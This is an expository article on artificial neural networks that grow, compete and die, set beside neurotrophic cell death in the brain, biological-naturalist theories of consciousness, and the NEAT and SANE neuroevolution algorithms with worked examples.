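# Artificial neural networks that grow, compete and die, and what they reproduce of living neurons

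## How brains grow and lose neurons, and how artificial networks copy this

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Its design comes from a simplified picture of the brain, in which each neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends out its own. Chatbots, translation programs and image recognisers all use these networks. In nearly all of them, an engineer chooses the number of artificial neurons before training, and that number stays the same.

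An embryo makes more neurons than it will keep. The neurons connect to one another and to muscles and organs, and then many of them die. For more than thirty years, researchers have built artificial networks that copy parts of this process. Some breed networks over many generations. Others grow a network from a few starting elements, or make its elements compete for something scarce and delete the losers. Most of this work has a practical aim, such as making a network smaller or able to keep learning for longer. It also bears on a philosophical dispute about consciousness, because some accounts tie experience to features of living cells, and growing, competing and dying look like such features.

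### Units, weights and learning

A unit is one artificial neuron. It produces a single number, its activation. To get this number the program multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One widely used function turns every negative sum into zero, and with it the activation of unit *j* is

$$a_j = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\,a_i\Big)$$

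where *a*ᵢ is the activation of a unit *i* in the layer below, *W*ᵢⱼ is the weight on the connection from *i* to *j*, and *b*ⱼ is a constant called the bias. A positive weight means that activity in *i* pushes *j* up, and a negative weight means that it holds *j* down. Even small networks contain a great many weights. Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, use one with 784 inputs, three layers of 100 units and ten outputs, which comes to 99,710 weights and biases.

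The weights start out random, so at first the network's answers are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. For a network that sorts pictures into ten categories, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct category. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and grows without limit as that probability shrinks. Calculus then yields the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

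$$W_{ij} \leftarrow W_{ij} - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

where *L* is the loss and *η* the size of the step. It then takes another batch of examples and does the same again, many thousands of times.

This procedure changes the weights and biases but not the set of units, so a unit that never responds to anything stays in the network. In one network that Jin and Li examined, more than nine tenths of the units in two of the three middle layers were inactive, and the computer went on calculating all of them. Jin and Li write that an artificial neuron "computes and learns, but it does not live". Whoever runs the machine supplies the memory and arithmetic that a useless unit takes up, and the unit itself needs nothing in order to persist. A trained network can be stored on a disk for ten years and loaded again with every unit exactly as it was.

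### Why so many young neurons die

Living neurons need a constant supply of oxygen. Williams and Herrup (1988), in *The Control of Neuron Number*, put the brain's share of a resting person's oxygen use at 18 per cent, though the brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's mass. In a developing animal, many neurons also survive only if they get support from other cells.

Young neurons send out long fibres, called axons, towards the cells they will signal to, known as their target, such as a muscle, a gland or another group of neurons. According to the neurotrophic hypothesis, the target makes too little of a survival factor to support all the neurons that reach it. Neurons that get enough of the factor live, and the rest die. Biologists call this trophic competition.

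The hypothesis grew out of experiments on embryos, before anyone had found a molecule that fit it. *Death of developing neurons* recounts that removing the target typically kills nearly all the neurons that would have connected to it. Enlarging the target saves some neurons that would otherwise have died, but never enough to restore the normal ratio of neurons to target cells, so Williams and Herrup infer that some of the loss has causes inside the neurons.

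The missing molecule turned out to be nerve growth factor, and its action is clearest in the superior cervical ganglion, a cluster of neurons in the neck. *Programmed cell death during neuronal development* (Kristiansen and Ham, 2014) describes how the factor keeps these neurons alive. Target tissues make limited amounts of it, and it binds to a receptor on the tip of the axon. The neuron carries the factor and receptor together back along the axon to its cell body, where the signal promotes growth and blocks the cell's death programme. About a third of these neurons normally die in the first two weeks after birth. Far fewer survived when experimenters injected newborn rats or mice with antibodies that neutralise the factor, and more survived when they injected the factor itself.

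In a dish, a neuron deprived of the factor dies over two to three days. It takes up less glucose and makes less protein, its fibres break into pieces, and its DNA fragments. Returning the factor after about 22 hours rescues only half of the neurons. Drugs that stop cells from making new proteins delay the death considerably, so the neuron apparently has to make some of the proteins that kill it.

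The proportion of neurons that die varies so much between species and types of neuron that Williams and Herrup see no point in an average. For retinal ganglion cells, which carry signals from the eye to the brain, they report no loss in fish and amphibians, 40 per cent in chickens, 60 to 70 per cent in rats, mice, rhesus monkeys and humans, and 80 per cent in cats.

Cell death seems to help match the number of neurons to the amount of muscle they control. In mutant chicks with missing or reduced wings, the number of surviving motor neurons rises linearly with the mass of the limb's muscle. Cell death also seems to save energy. Roundworms with a mutation that blocks it have about 20 per cent more neurons than normal worms. They move, mate and lay eggs without any visible defect, but they produce 15 to 30 per cent fewer offspring, presumably because the extra neurons use energy.

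Later work indicates that some neurons enter the competition with an advantage, whereas the classic form of the hypothesis assumes that all start with equal chances. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *A cell fitness selection model for neuronal survival during development*, tested this assumption on sensory neurons in mouse embryos, about half of which normally survive. Before the period of cell death began, they labelled a small sample, mostly neurons with high levels of the receptor for the relevant survival factor. The labelled neurons' share of the population then rose from 11.6 to 20.9 per cent, whereas equal chances of survival would have left it unchanged. When the researchers labelled neurons without regard to the receptor, the share did not change.

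Single growth factors explain survival well in the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord. Inside, according to *Death of developing neurons*, electrical activity and mechanisms within the neuron seem to matter more. *Neural cell competition sculpting brain from cradle to grave* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that many neurons die during development in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but that direct evidence that they compete for survival is lacking. In one experiment it cites, transplanted young inhibitory neurons that lacked the receptor for a major brain growth factor survived about as well as normal ones. An artificial network that rations a single nutrient among its units is therefore more like the ganglion in the neck than the cortex. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about experience from such a network, since most people would look for experience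 first in the cortex.

### Evolution, development and learning

Three processes shape a nervous system at very different speeds. Evolution changes the genome over many generations. Development builds one individual from a genome that stays essentially the same. Learning adjusts the individual's nervous system in response to experience, mostly by changing connections.

Williams and Herrup divide the history of a nervous system in almost the same way. Their "genetic" nervous system is a set of abstract instructions, such as how many neurons a given stem cell should produce or how much target a neuron needs. The embryonic nervous system forms as cells carry out those instructions, and the number of neurons then depends on how the cells interact. In the last phase the animal uses its brain, and the changes are mainly to branches, synapses (the junctions between neurons) and receptors. They stress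 that the phases overlap. For example, the number of neurons still changes in adult canaries. By one count, part of their brain circuit for song shrinks from 41,000 neurons in spring to 25,000 in autumn and winter.

Some abilities that seem learned are products of evolution, and *Adapting to time* (2024) gives the barn owl as an example. The owl finds its prey by comparing when a sound reaches each ear, using neurons that evolved to handle tiny differences in time. Most artificial networks have no counterpart to this. They learn weights and biases, and their designers leave out the timing of signals or hold it constant.

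Neuroevolution, the artificial counterpart of evolution, builds networks by variation and selection. Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues (2026) describe the cycle in *Evolution of Neural Networks*. The program keeps a population of encodings, for example lists of numbers, and decodes each into a network. It tests every network on the task, keeps the encodings of the good ones and discards the rest. Then it makes new encodings by combining parts of two parents (crossover) and making random changes (mutation). Gradient learning requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, whereas neuroevolution needs only a score for each network. It can therefore also search over things that have no gradient, such as whether a connection exists. However, the computer has to build and test a great many networks that it will discard.

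Development is the time scale most often missing from artificial networks. An ordinary network starts at full size with random weights. A few systems use a developmental encoding, a genome that holds instructions for growing a network rather than a list of its connections, so a short genome can produce a large network.

Researchers can also combine the time scales. Miikkulainen and colleagues describe methods that evolve starting weights from which a network learns quickly. A simulated running robot with such weights adapts within seconds when the experimenters start rewarding it for running in a different direction. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) combines evolution with development by searching for connection rules that keep an agent's behaviour stable while its network is still changing. Animals face the same problem. A young fish, for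 example, has to swim while its brain is still developing.

Gradient training fits poorly into the scheme of evolution, development and learning. It resembles learning because examples change the weights of one particular network. But it starts from random weights and produces all of the network's abilities, which in animals come largely from evolution and development. In most products, it also ends before the first customer uses the network.

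### What selection can act on

Animal evolution and neuroevolution both usually select whole individuals. A network that scores well passes on its entire encoding, including the useless parts.

Selection can also act on groups. Some neuroevolution systems keep separate populations of modules, assemble complete networks from them, and select modules based on how well the complete networks score. The biologist Gerald Edelman proposed that groups of neurons in the brain are selected during an animal's life, which he called "neuronal Darwinism". *Matter & Mind Matter* (2022) traces the phrase to the parallels Edelman saw between evolution and brain development.

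Trophic competition takes place between single neurons, and the artificial versions of it between single units. Connections also compete. Several axon branches may contact the same cell early in life and then compete until one is left, and Li and colleagues describe similar competition between the branches of a single neuron. *Quantitative assessment of computational models for retinotopic map formation* explains that mathematical models of such competition differ in whether the rivals use up a shared resource or interfere with each other directly. Models of the first kind often simplify the competition by holding the total weight of a neuron's synapses constant, so that one synapse can gain only what the others lose.

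Selection among neurons differs from selection in evolution, where the winners reproduce and their descendants inherit what made them win. A neuron that wins its trophic competition survives but leaves no descendants, because it has almost always stopped dividing by then. The stem cells that produce neurons do compete by dividing. Li and colleagues report that the most prolific tenth of them in the mouse forebrain generate 30 to 40 per cent of the offspring. Jin and Li merge the two stages in their networks, where a well-fed unit divides and a starved one dies. That may be good engineering, but ordinary neurons don't divide when they are well fed.

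### Gaining a feature or describing it

Neurons in the neck and units in Jin and Li's network both compete for a limited supply. A neuron that loses takes up less sugar, its fibres break up and its DNA breaks into fragments. A unit loses when a stored number drops below a threshold, and the program then sets the unit's weights to zero and frees its place in memory.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what the system is made of, so they can regard much of this difference as detail. In both cases, supply depends on use, one competitor's gain is another's loss, and the loser stops affecting the rest. Biological naturalists hold that only living systems can be conscious, and will answer that the unit was never alive and had nothing to lose. Some appeal to autopoiesis, a living system's continual production of its own material parts and boundary,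 since no unit produces any material.

The disagreement is about whether a network whose units grow, compete and die has gained what living neurons have, or only a description of it. The answer depends on the difference between simulating a process, which means computing a model of it, and realising it, which means the process itself occurs. A program that models addition also realises it, because the program does add numbers, but a program that models digestion doesn't digest any food. Competition is harder to classify. The units do take supply from one another and the losers do disappear, but the supply is a number, and so is everything it sustains.

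## What biological views say experience depends on

In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) explains that biological naturalists think a brain and a computer never do exactly the same things, whatever program the computer runs, and that some of the differences matter for consciousness. They need not believe that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and still differ in consciousness. People often take biological views to mean that only flesh can feel, whatever a silicon system does, but most defenders don't mean this. Defenders disagree about which differences matter, so an artificial network that fails by one defender's standard may come close by another's.

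### From perception to the living cell

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues that consciousness probably belongs only to living systems. He starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts sensory signals and compares its predictions with the signals that arrive. The brain revises its predictions until the mismatch, called prediction error, is small. What a person sees or hears is the resulting best guess about what caused the signals. An animal can also reduce the error by acting to bring about the signals it expects, which researchers call active inference.

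The brain also predicts signals about the body's own condition, such as blood pressure, mainly to control that condition rather than to find out about it. A prediction can then work as a target. If the signals differ from it, the body can change its condition until they match. The target may also have to move. For example, blood pressure rises briefly when a person stands up, which prevents fainting. Seth suggests that prediction may have evolved mainly for this kind of regulation. He also uses it to explain why emotions feel different from sights. Emotions feel good or bad, which suits keeping the body within safe limits, whereas vision presents objects in space, which suits finding out what is there.

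Regulation continues below the level of organs, since every cell, including every neuron, works to keep itself intact. Seth describes this with the concept of autopoiesis, or self-production, which he takes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, including those of its membrane, and the membrane holds together the reactions that make them. A car factory, by contrast, does not make itself. Engineers can separate a computer program from the machine that runs it. Seth argues that a cell's activity cannot be separated from its material in this way, because the activity produces the material.

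He then makes the same journey in reverse, from the cell up to perception, using a mathematical theory called the free energy principle. An organism can survive in only a small range of states, so it has to avoid states that would be very improbable for an organism of its kind. The improbability of a sensory signal *s* is its surprisal, −ln *p*(*s*). An organism has no way to measure long-run surprisal directly, but it can reduce a quantity that is never smaller than the surprisal, the variational free energy *F*:

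$$F = -\ln p(s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid s)\,\big] \;\ge\; -\ln p(s)$$

*x* stands for the hidden causes of the signal, *q*(*x*) for the organism's current guess about them, and *p*(*x* | *s*) for the best possible guess given the signal. *D* measures how far apart the two guesses are and can't fall below zero. An organism can lower *F* by improving its guess, which is perception. It can also act so that it receives less surprising signals, for example by moving into the shade before it overheats. Under some simplifying assumptions, lowering *F* amounts to reducing prediction error, so the same mathematics can describe a bacterium staying intact and a person recognising a face.

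Seth goes further and suggests that this statistical free energy and the thermodynamic free energy that cells use in metabolism are in some physical sense the same thing. He bases this partly on Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. But Landauer's principle applies to computer chips as well as to neurons, so it is no reason to think that prediction needs living matter. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the equivalence and the larger claims of the free energy principle.

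Critics also dispute the step from these mechanisms to consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* reports an objection from the philosopher Matthias Michel, who points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast minimise free energy too, and that people digest food and fight infections through the same living bodies without being conscious of it. Autopoiesis and prediction therefore can't be what separates conscious processes from unconscious ones. Seth could reply that a condition may be necessary for consciousness and still be common among things that lack it. But then he needs a reason to think it necessary, and Leonard Dung, another philosopher who replied to him, finds none in Seth's article. Seth does argue that bodily regulation explains features of experience, such as the goodness or badness of emotions. This gives some support to a link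 between experience and the regulation of a body, but much less to a link with the chemistry by which each cell rebuilds itself.

### Spikes that may protect the neuron

Seth's most concrete example of a tie between signalling and self-maintenance concerns spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. Neurons often fire without an apparent trigger, even though each spike uses energy. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis*, propose that some of these spikes protect the neuron from its own chemistry.

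Neurons get their energy from a molecule called ATP. Structures called mitochondria make it from its used-up form, ADP, by passing electrons along a chain of proteins. A neuron that receives few signals uses little ATP, so ADP becomes scarce and ATP production nearly stalls. Electrons then leak from the chain and form reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell. Very heavy energy use also produces more of them, so the danger is lowest at moderate energy use. Muscle cells can store surplus energy, but neurons are not known to keep long-term reserves, and up to 80 per cent of a neuron's ATP may be used to process incoming signals. When those signals stop, a spike would use some ATP, return ADP to the mitochondria and get the electrons moving again.

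Chintaluri and Vogels tested the idea in computer models, including a network of 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. When they switched off the network's outside input, its activity collapsed. The build-up of unused energy then made some neurons fire, and these set off the rest. The model also reproduced the irregular bursts that experimenters see in living tissue. Some evidence also comes from fruit flies, in which certain neurons that control sleep fire faster when reactive oxygen species build up, because the chemical change alters one of their potassium channels.

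Chintaluri and Vogels hypothesize that some spikes protect neurons, so Seth overstates their work when he describes it as showing this. They write that researchers have observed the build-up during low energy use only in other kinds of cell, not in neurons. They propose a direct test, which is to use an electric current to silence Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. If the hypothesis is right, the silenced cells should accumulate ATP and reactive oxygen species and die sooner.

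If the hypothesis is right, a spike can both send a signal to other neurons and help maintain the neuron that fires it. An artificial unit's activation only sends a signal, so inactivity does the unit no harm, though it might harm a living neuron.

### How much Seth claims

Seth separates an epistemic claim from an ontological one. The epistemic claim is that nobody can understand human experience without taking into account that humans are living, self-sustaining organisms. Seth considers this the easier claim to defend, though it depends on accepting predictive processing. The ontological claim is that consciousness itself depends on its living basis. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. They might hold that human fear makes sense only as part of keeping a body alive, but that a machine could have experiences of some other kind, which would need a different explanation.

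The ontological claim also comes in a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, consciousness depends on what a system does, including processes that go beyond digital computation, such as continuous electrical fields and very precise timing. Perhaps only some materials, or only living ones, can support these processes, but the processes are still distinct from the material. In the strong form, the material itself is part of what matters, as real food is part of digestion. Seth leans towards the strong form and concludes that a conscious machine would have to be alive in some relevant sense, though he adds that his case "may well be wrong in the details, or wrong altogether".

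Seth rejects two positions more extreme than his own. He rejects biopsychism, the view that all living things are conscious, because he thinks consciousness may require an organism to combine many kinds of signal from its body and surroundings in order to survive, which some organisms may not need to do. He leaves open what distinguishes conscious life from the rest. He also rejects carbon chauvinism, the view that only carbon-based life can be conscious, because life with some other chemistry might carry out the same processes. He therefore doesn't rule out a conscious computer just because it is made of silicon, but it would have to do what living matter does, at many scales at once.

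### Beings that have to keep going

Seth opens his positive case with a line from the philosopher Hans Jonas: "The organism has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence". An organism dies if its metabolism stops, whereas a stone remains a stone without doing anything. Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* explains that, for Jonas, the difference between life and death lies in this continuing activity rather than in any particular material component. Jonas called the condition "needful freedom". An organism is free because it keeps replacing its atoms and so does not depend on any particular ones, but it is needful because it can never stop replacing them.

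Jonas concluded from this that an organism has an interest in its own existence. However, Dheur and Saupe's *ADN, métabolisme et individualité dans la biologie philosophique de Hans Jonas* examines a short appendix in which he claimed that DNA and the neurons of higher animals are exceptions in the body, standing outside metabolism because their material stays the same. Seth takes nearly the opposite view, describing a neuron as a cell that regenerates the conditions of its own existence. Applying Jonas's argument to single neurons therefore requires correcting his claim that they stand outside metabolism.

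Later philosophers connected his ideas with autopoiesis. Weber and Varela (2002), in *Life after Kant*, argue that organisms have real purposes, which arise from the way they produce themselves. Many thinkers since Kant have held instead that organisms only seem to have purposes, because observers describe them that way. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees because someone set it to 20, and nothing happens to the thermostat if the room gets cold. A mammal, by contrast, dies if its body temperature goes outside limits that nobody chose.

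The philosopher Evan Thompson (2011) adds that something recognisably alive needs adaptivity as well as autopoiesis. Autopoiesis only distinguishes a system that continues from one that falls apart, whereas an adaptive system responds to whether its situation is getting better or worse before it collapses.

Thompson sees a deep continuity between life and mind, but he finds the case for biopsychism, the view that every living thing feels, plausible yet inconclusive. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?* (2022), he argues that there is a gap between responding to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which helps keep it alive, but it doesn't follow that sugar feels good to it. According to *Biopsychism, Minimal Life, and Sentience* (2018), Jonas did argue for biopsychism.

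### Metabolism and brain rhythms

In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, Godfrey-Smith starts from the metabolism inside a cell, which takes place in water at the scale of nanometres. Matter at that scale behaves very differently from the parts of a machine. Water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, with forces much stronger than any the cell's own parts can exert. Godfrey-Smith calls this a "molecular storm", a phrase he takes from the biophysicist Peter Hoffman. The cell works by slightly biasing the random motion so that, on average, it produces something useful. He thinks life could hardly have arisen at any other scale, because this is the only one at which complex, partly orderly processes run without anything outside to power the motion.

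Cells also sense and respond. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the level of a chemical now with the level a few seconds ago. It keeps swimming straight if conditions are improving, and tumbles and heads in a random direction if they are getting worse. Godfrey-Smith calls the bacterium a subject in a minimal sense. He doesn't apply the term to a digital camera, which also senses and computes, because the camera doesn't maintain a metabolism or control its own boundary. He thinks experience needs richer forms of sensing and action, such as those that animals evolved, though he doesn't rule out that bacteria have experiences.

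In animals with brains, he finds no sharp line between handling information and staying alive. Nitric oxide, for example, is a small molecule that affects how connections between neurons change. It spreads freely through brain tissue, and neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells all release it and take it up. Neurons also change through use. A neuron given the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, and the brain can use this variation when it learns. Computer engineers work hard to prevent such changes in hardware.

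Godfrey-Smith presents his view as a kind of functionalism. He accepts that a computer can really learn or perceive, if those words are meant in a broad sense. But he thinks the finer details of what living cells do may matter for experience, and a computer doesn't share them. This makes his position harder to dismiss than a bare preference for living material, but he still has to say which details matter. His example of nitric oxide shows that signalling and upkeep are mixed together in the brain, but not that experience depends on the mixture.

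In a more recent paper, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) suggests more specifically that experience depends on a combination of two kinds of brain activity. One is the spikes that pass from neuron to neuron. The other is slower, more diffuse electrical rhythms across large parts of the brain, which researchers can record from outside the skull. These rhythms arise as charged particles move back and forth across cell membranes, often too weakly to cause a spike. The spikes and rhythms affect each other.

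Much of his evidence comes from insects. In one experiment, Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. Each flicker left a trace in the fly's brain, so the researchers could tell which object it was attending to. Flies usually prefer the larger object, but the researchers linked the small one with reward by using light to activate a reward circuit in the fly's brain. Afterwards the flies attended to the small object more often, and a beta rhythm in their brains synchronized with its flicker. Rhythms of the same general kind accompany attention in humans.

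The experiment shows that the rhythm and attention go together, but the rhythm could still be a by-product. Better evidence would come from changing a rhythm and observing the effect. Godfrey-Smith cites studies in which an electrical device on the scalp made one slow rhythm more synchronised, and people then did better at memory tasks. But people can remember more without having a different kind of experience. The philosopher Ned Block also objects that modern electric lights flicker constantly and might be expected to disturb the brain's rhythms. If the rhythms matter a great deal to consciousness, the lights should have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it.

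Another reason he takes the rhythms seriously is that their structure resembles that of experience. At any moment, a person may be attending to one thing while mood, tiredness, background noise and the feeling of the body all affect the whole experience. Similarly, many influences can modify a brain-wide pattern at once. The resemblance is suggestive, but plenty of systems that nobody thinks are conscious, such as the weather, also have large patterns with many influences.

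A program can calculate how such rhythms would behave, but Godfrey-Smith requires the machine to physically have them. That would take new hardware whose parts have something like cell membranes. He adds that such a machine "might not have to be alive", so he may not be a biological naturalist by Seth's definition, even though he uses the name for his own view.

### Six features to look for

These accounts together suggest six features of living neurons that one can look for in an artificial network:

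1. The system produces its own parts and its own boundary. This is autopoiesis, which Seth takes from Maturana and Varela.
2. Something is at stake for each unit as well as for the whole. The idea comes from Seth's claim that single neurons maintain themselves. Godfrey-Smith also mentions the goal-directedness of individual cells as a possible factor in consciousness.
3. The system depends on real energy and matter. Godfrey-Smith's account of metabolism is the main source, and the strong form of Seth's view requires it too.
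4. The system's own viability sets the standard of survival, with no designer to choose it. This comes from Jonas, Weber and Varela, and Thompson.
5. Signalling can't be separated from upkeep. Godfrey-Smith argues for this in the brain generally, and Seth supports it with Chintaluri and Vogels's hypothesis about spikes.
6. Activity is continuous and integrated on a large scale. This is Godfrey-Smith's proposal about brain rhythms.

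The list is a tool for comparison, and none of these writers says experience requires all six features. Jonas and Thompson base their arguments on metabolism and self-production and do not appeal to brain rhythms. Godfrey-Smith's later work makes those rhythms central and leaves open whether a conscious system must produce itself.

Some of the six features require others, while some can occur separately. Nothing can produce its own material parts without using energy and matter. But a robot that has to keep its battery charged and its joints in repair depends on energy and matter without being autopoietic, because it doesn't make its own battery or joints. Seth accepts that such a robot could regulate itself in a real though non-biological way. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, we can't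 tell which of the six features a network has just from knowing that it runs on a computer.

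## Evolving whole networks and single neurons: NEAT and SANE

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) and SANE (Symbiotic, Adaptive Neuro-Evolution) are neuroevolution algorithms from the University of Texas at Austin. NEAT breeds whole networks, which tend to get larger over the generations, while SANE breeds single units and assembles them into networks of a fixed size. Both rely on a fitness function, the designer's rule for scoring how well a network does its task.

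### How NEAT networks get larger

In most early neuroevolution, the designer fixed a network's topology (its arrangement of units and connections), and the program evolved only the weights. Researchers disagreed about whether evolving the topology too was worthwhile. Frédéric Gruau and colleagues had evolved structures that solved a hard balancing problem, but a method with a fixed topology then solved it five times faster by restarting with a random number of units whenever it got stuck. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Evolving Neural Networks through Augmenting Topologies*, argued that evolving the topology is worthwhile if the networks start as small as possible.

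A NEAT genome has node genes, which list the network's input, output and hidden units, and connection genes. Each connection gene records where a connection starts and ends, its weight, whether it is switched on, and a number that marks when it first appeared. The genome therefore describes every unit and connection and contains no instructions for growing them. In the first generation, every network's inputs connect directly to its outputs, and there are no hidden units.

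Most mutations change weights, but two kinds change the structure. One adds a connection with a random weight between two units that had none. The other inserts a unit into an existing connection. The program switches off the old connection and creates two new ones, one into the new unit with a weight of 1 and one out of it with the old connection's weight. This changes the signal only slightly, so the mutation does little immediate damage. Structural mutations are rare. In most of the experiments, the probability of adding a unit was 0.03 and that of adding a connection was 0.05.

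These mutations can add genes and switch off connections, but they never delete genes or units. A network also doesn't gain units while it is running, so a NEAT network "grows" only in the sense that it may be larger than its ancestors.

### Matching genes by their history

Crossover between two neural networks often ruins the child. Suppose two networks have hidden units that do the same three jobs, but one genome lists them as A, B, C and the other as C, B, A. A child that takes its first unit from the second parent and the rest from the first gets C, B, C, with two copies of C and no A. A genome can list *n* hidden units in *n*! orders, which is six for three units and more than three million for ten.

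NEAT avoids this by giving each new connection gene the next number in a running count, which the gene's descendants keep. If the same structural change happens twice in one generation, both copies get the same number. The program can then line up two genomes by their genes' numbers, which Stanley and Miikkulainen call historical markings, without analysing what the networks do.

The genes in the following example come from an illustration in their paper, but the weights are invented. Units 1 to 3 are inputs, unit 4 is the output, and units 5 and 6 are hidden.

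| Marking | Connection | Weight in genome A | Weight in genome B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 → 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | matching |
| 2 | 2 → 4 | −0.5 (off) | −0.1 (off) | matching |
| 3 | 3 → 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | matching |
| 4 | 2 → 5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | matching |
| 5 | 5 → 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 (off) | matching |
| 6 | 5 → 6 | absent | present | disjoint |
| 7 | 6 → 4 | absent | present | disjoint |
| 8 | 1 → 5 | present | absent | disjoint |
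| 9 | 3 → 5 | absent | present | excess |
| 10 | 1 → 6 | absent | present | excess |

Genes that only one parent has are disjoint if their markings fall within the other parent's range, and excess if they lie beyond it. Genome A's markings end at 8, so genes 9 and 10 are excess. The child takes each matching gene from either parent at random, and takes all disjoint and excess genes from the fitter parent. If B is fitter, the child inherits unit 6 with its connections but not gene 8.

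The markings also give a measure of how far apart two genomes are:

$$\delta = \frac{c_1 E}{N} + \frac{c_2 D}{N} + c_3\,\overline{W}$$

*E* is the number of excess genes, *D* the number of disjoint genes, and *W* the mean difference between the weights of matching genes, including those switched off. *N* is the number of genes in the larger genome, though it can be set to 1 when both have fewer than 20. The constants *c* set how much each part counts, and in most of the experiments they were 1, 1 and 0.4. In the example, the five weight differences are 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.8 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.4. With *N* = 1,

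$$\delta = 2 + 3 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 5.16$$

The usual distance threshold was 3, so A and B would belong to different species. If the program divided by *N* = 9 instead, the distance would be about 0.72 and they would share a species. The designer's settings therefore partly determine how NEAT groups networks into species.

### Protecting new structures

A new unit usually lowers a network's score at first, because the weights around it have not adjusted. If all networks competed together, the larger network would lose before it could improve. NEAT therefore lets networks compete mainly within their own species. Each generation, the program compares every genome with one representative of each existing species and puts it in the first species whose representative is similar enough, or in a new species if none is.

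The program then divides each network's fitness by the number of networks in its species,

$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{n_s}$$

and allots offspring to each species in proportion to the sum of these adjusted scores. That sum is simply the species' average fitness. A species with a hundred networks therefore gets no more offspring than a species with five and the same average, so a large species cannot crowd out a small one by numbers alone. A species whose best score has not improved for 15 generations normally gets no offspring.

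Stanley and Miikkulainen followed the species through one run with a population of 150. The original species, which had the simplest networks, shrank for a long time and died out in generation 21. In generation 28, a younger species gained a connection that let it combine a cart's position with other signals, and it solved the task a generation later. It had only 38 members then, and most of the species that had fallen behind were still present.

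### Balancing two poles

The task in that run was to control a simulated cart with two poles hinged to it, one a metre long and the other ten centimetres. The network pushes the cart along a short track and has to keep both poles up for 100,000 time steps, or about half an hour of simulated time. In the easier version, the network receives the positions and velocities of the cart and poles. NEAT needed an average of 3,600 evaluations, each a test of one network, while conventional neuroevolution needed 80,000. But Enforced Subpopulations (ESP), the fixed-topology method with the restarts, needed 3,800, which is not significantly more than NEAT. NEAT's solutions had between zero and four hidden units, compared with ten for ESP.

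The harder version withholds the velocities, so the network needs some memory of earlier positions. NEAT needed 33,184 evaluations, ESP 169,466, and Gruau's method 840,000. All three methods' solutions coped about equally well with new starting positions. ESP had to restart about four times per solution, whereas NEAT never did, and without the restarts the two would have been about equally fast. One NEAT solution used a single hidden unit with a connection back to itself to detect whether the poles were moving together or apart, so it didn't need to work out each pole's velocity.

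Stanley and Miikkulainen also removed parts of NEAT and ran the easier version again.

| Version | Average evaluations to a solution | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full NEAT | 3,600 | 0% |
| No crossover | 5,557 | 0% |
| Random starting networks | 23,033 | 5% |
| Random starting networks and no speciation | 25,600 | 25% |
| No growth, with ten hidden units throughout | 30,239 | 80% |

They conclude that every component is necessary, but the evidence is uneven. The averages leave out failed runs, so the average for the version without growth comes from only four successful runs out of 20. The version without speciation had to start from random networks, because new structures would not have survived, so it should be compared with the other version that started randomly. It was only slightly slower than that version, though it failed in five runs instead of one. ESP, whose networks never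 grew, solved the same task about as fast as full NEAT, so the task does not require growth even though NEAT does.

### Scoring single units in SANE

SANE, the earlier of the two methods, evolves a population of hidden units instead of a population of networks (Moriarty and Miikkulainen, 1996, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*). A unit's genome is a short list of connections, each specifying a weight and one of the network's inputs or outputs. One unit might take input 1 with a weight of −0.8 and send its activation to outputs 5 and 7 with weights of −1.4 and 0.3. Such a unit can do almost nothing by itself, so the program has to test it in a network with other units.

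In the simplest form of the algorithm, the program picks units at random, connects them as the hidden layer of a network, and tests the network on the task. It adds the network's score to the total of every unit that took part. After many such tests, it divides each unit's total by the number of networks the unit served in:

$$f_u = \frac{1}{m_u}\sum_{k \,\ni\, u} F_k$$

where *F*ₖ is the score of network *k* and *m*ᵤ is the number of networks that contained unit *u*. The best units then breed, and their offspring overwrite the worst.

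A good unit can get a low score because it had bad partners, and averaging over many networks reduces this problem. Richards, Moriarty and Miikkulainen, in *Evolving Neural Networks to Play Go*, kept 4,000 units for a nine-by-nine board and built 200 networks of 500 units in each generation, so each unit appeared in 25 networks on average. They report that random assembly works on simpler problems but often stalls on harder ones, because it keeps no record of which units work well together. Their version therefore also evolves a population of blueprints, which are lists of units to combine. Within a few hundred generations, it produced networks that beat a simple Go program. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (2011) describes a refinement that bases a unit's fitness only on the best networks it appeared in.

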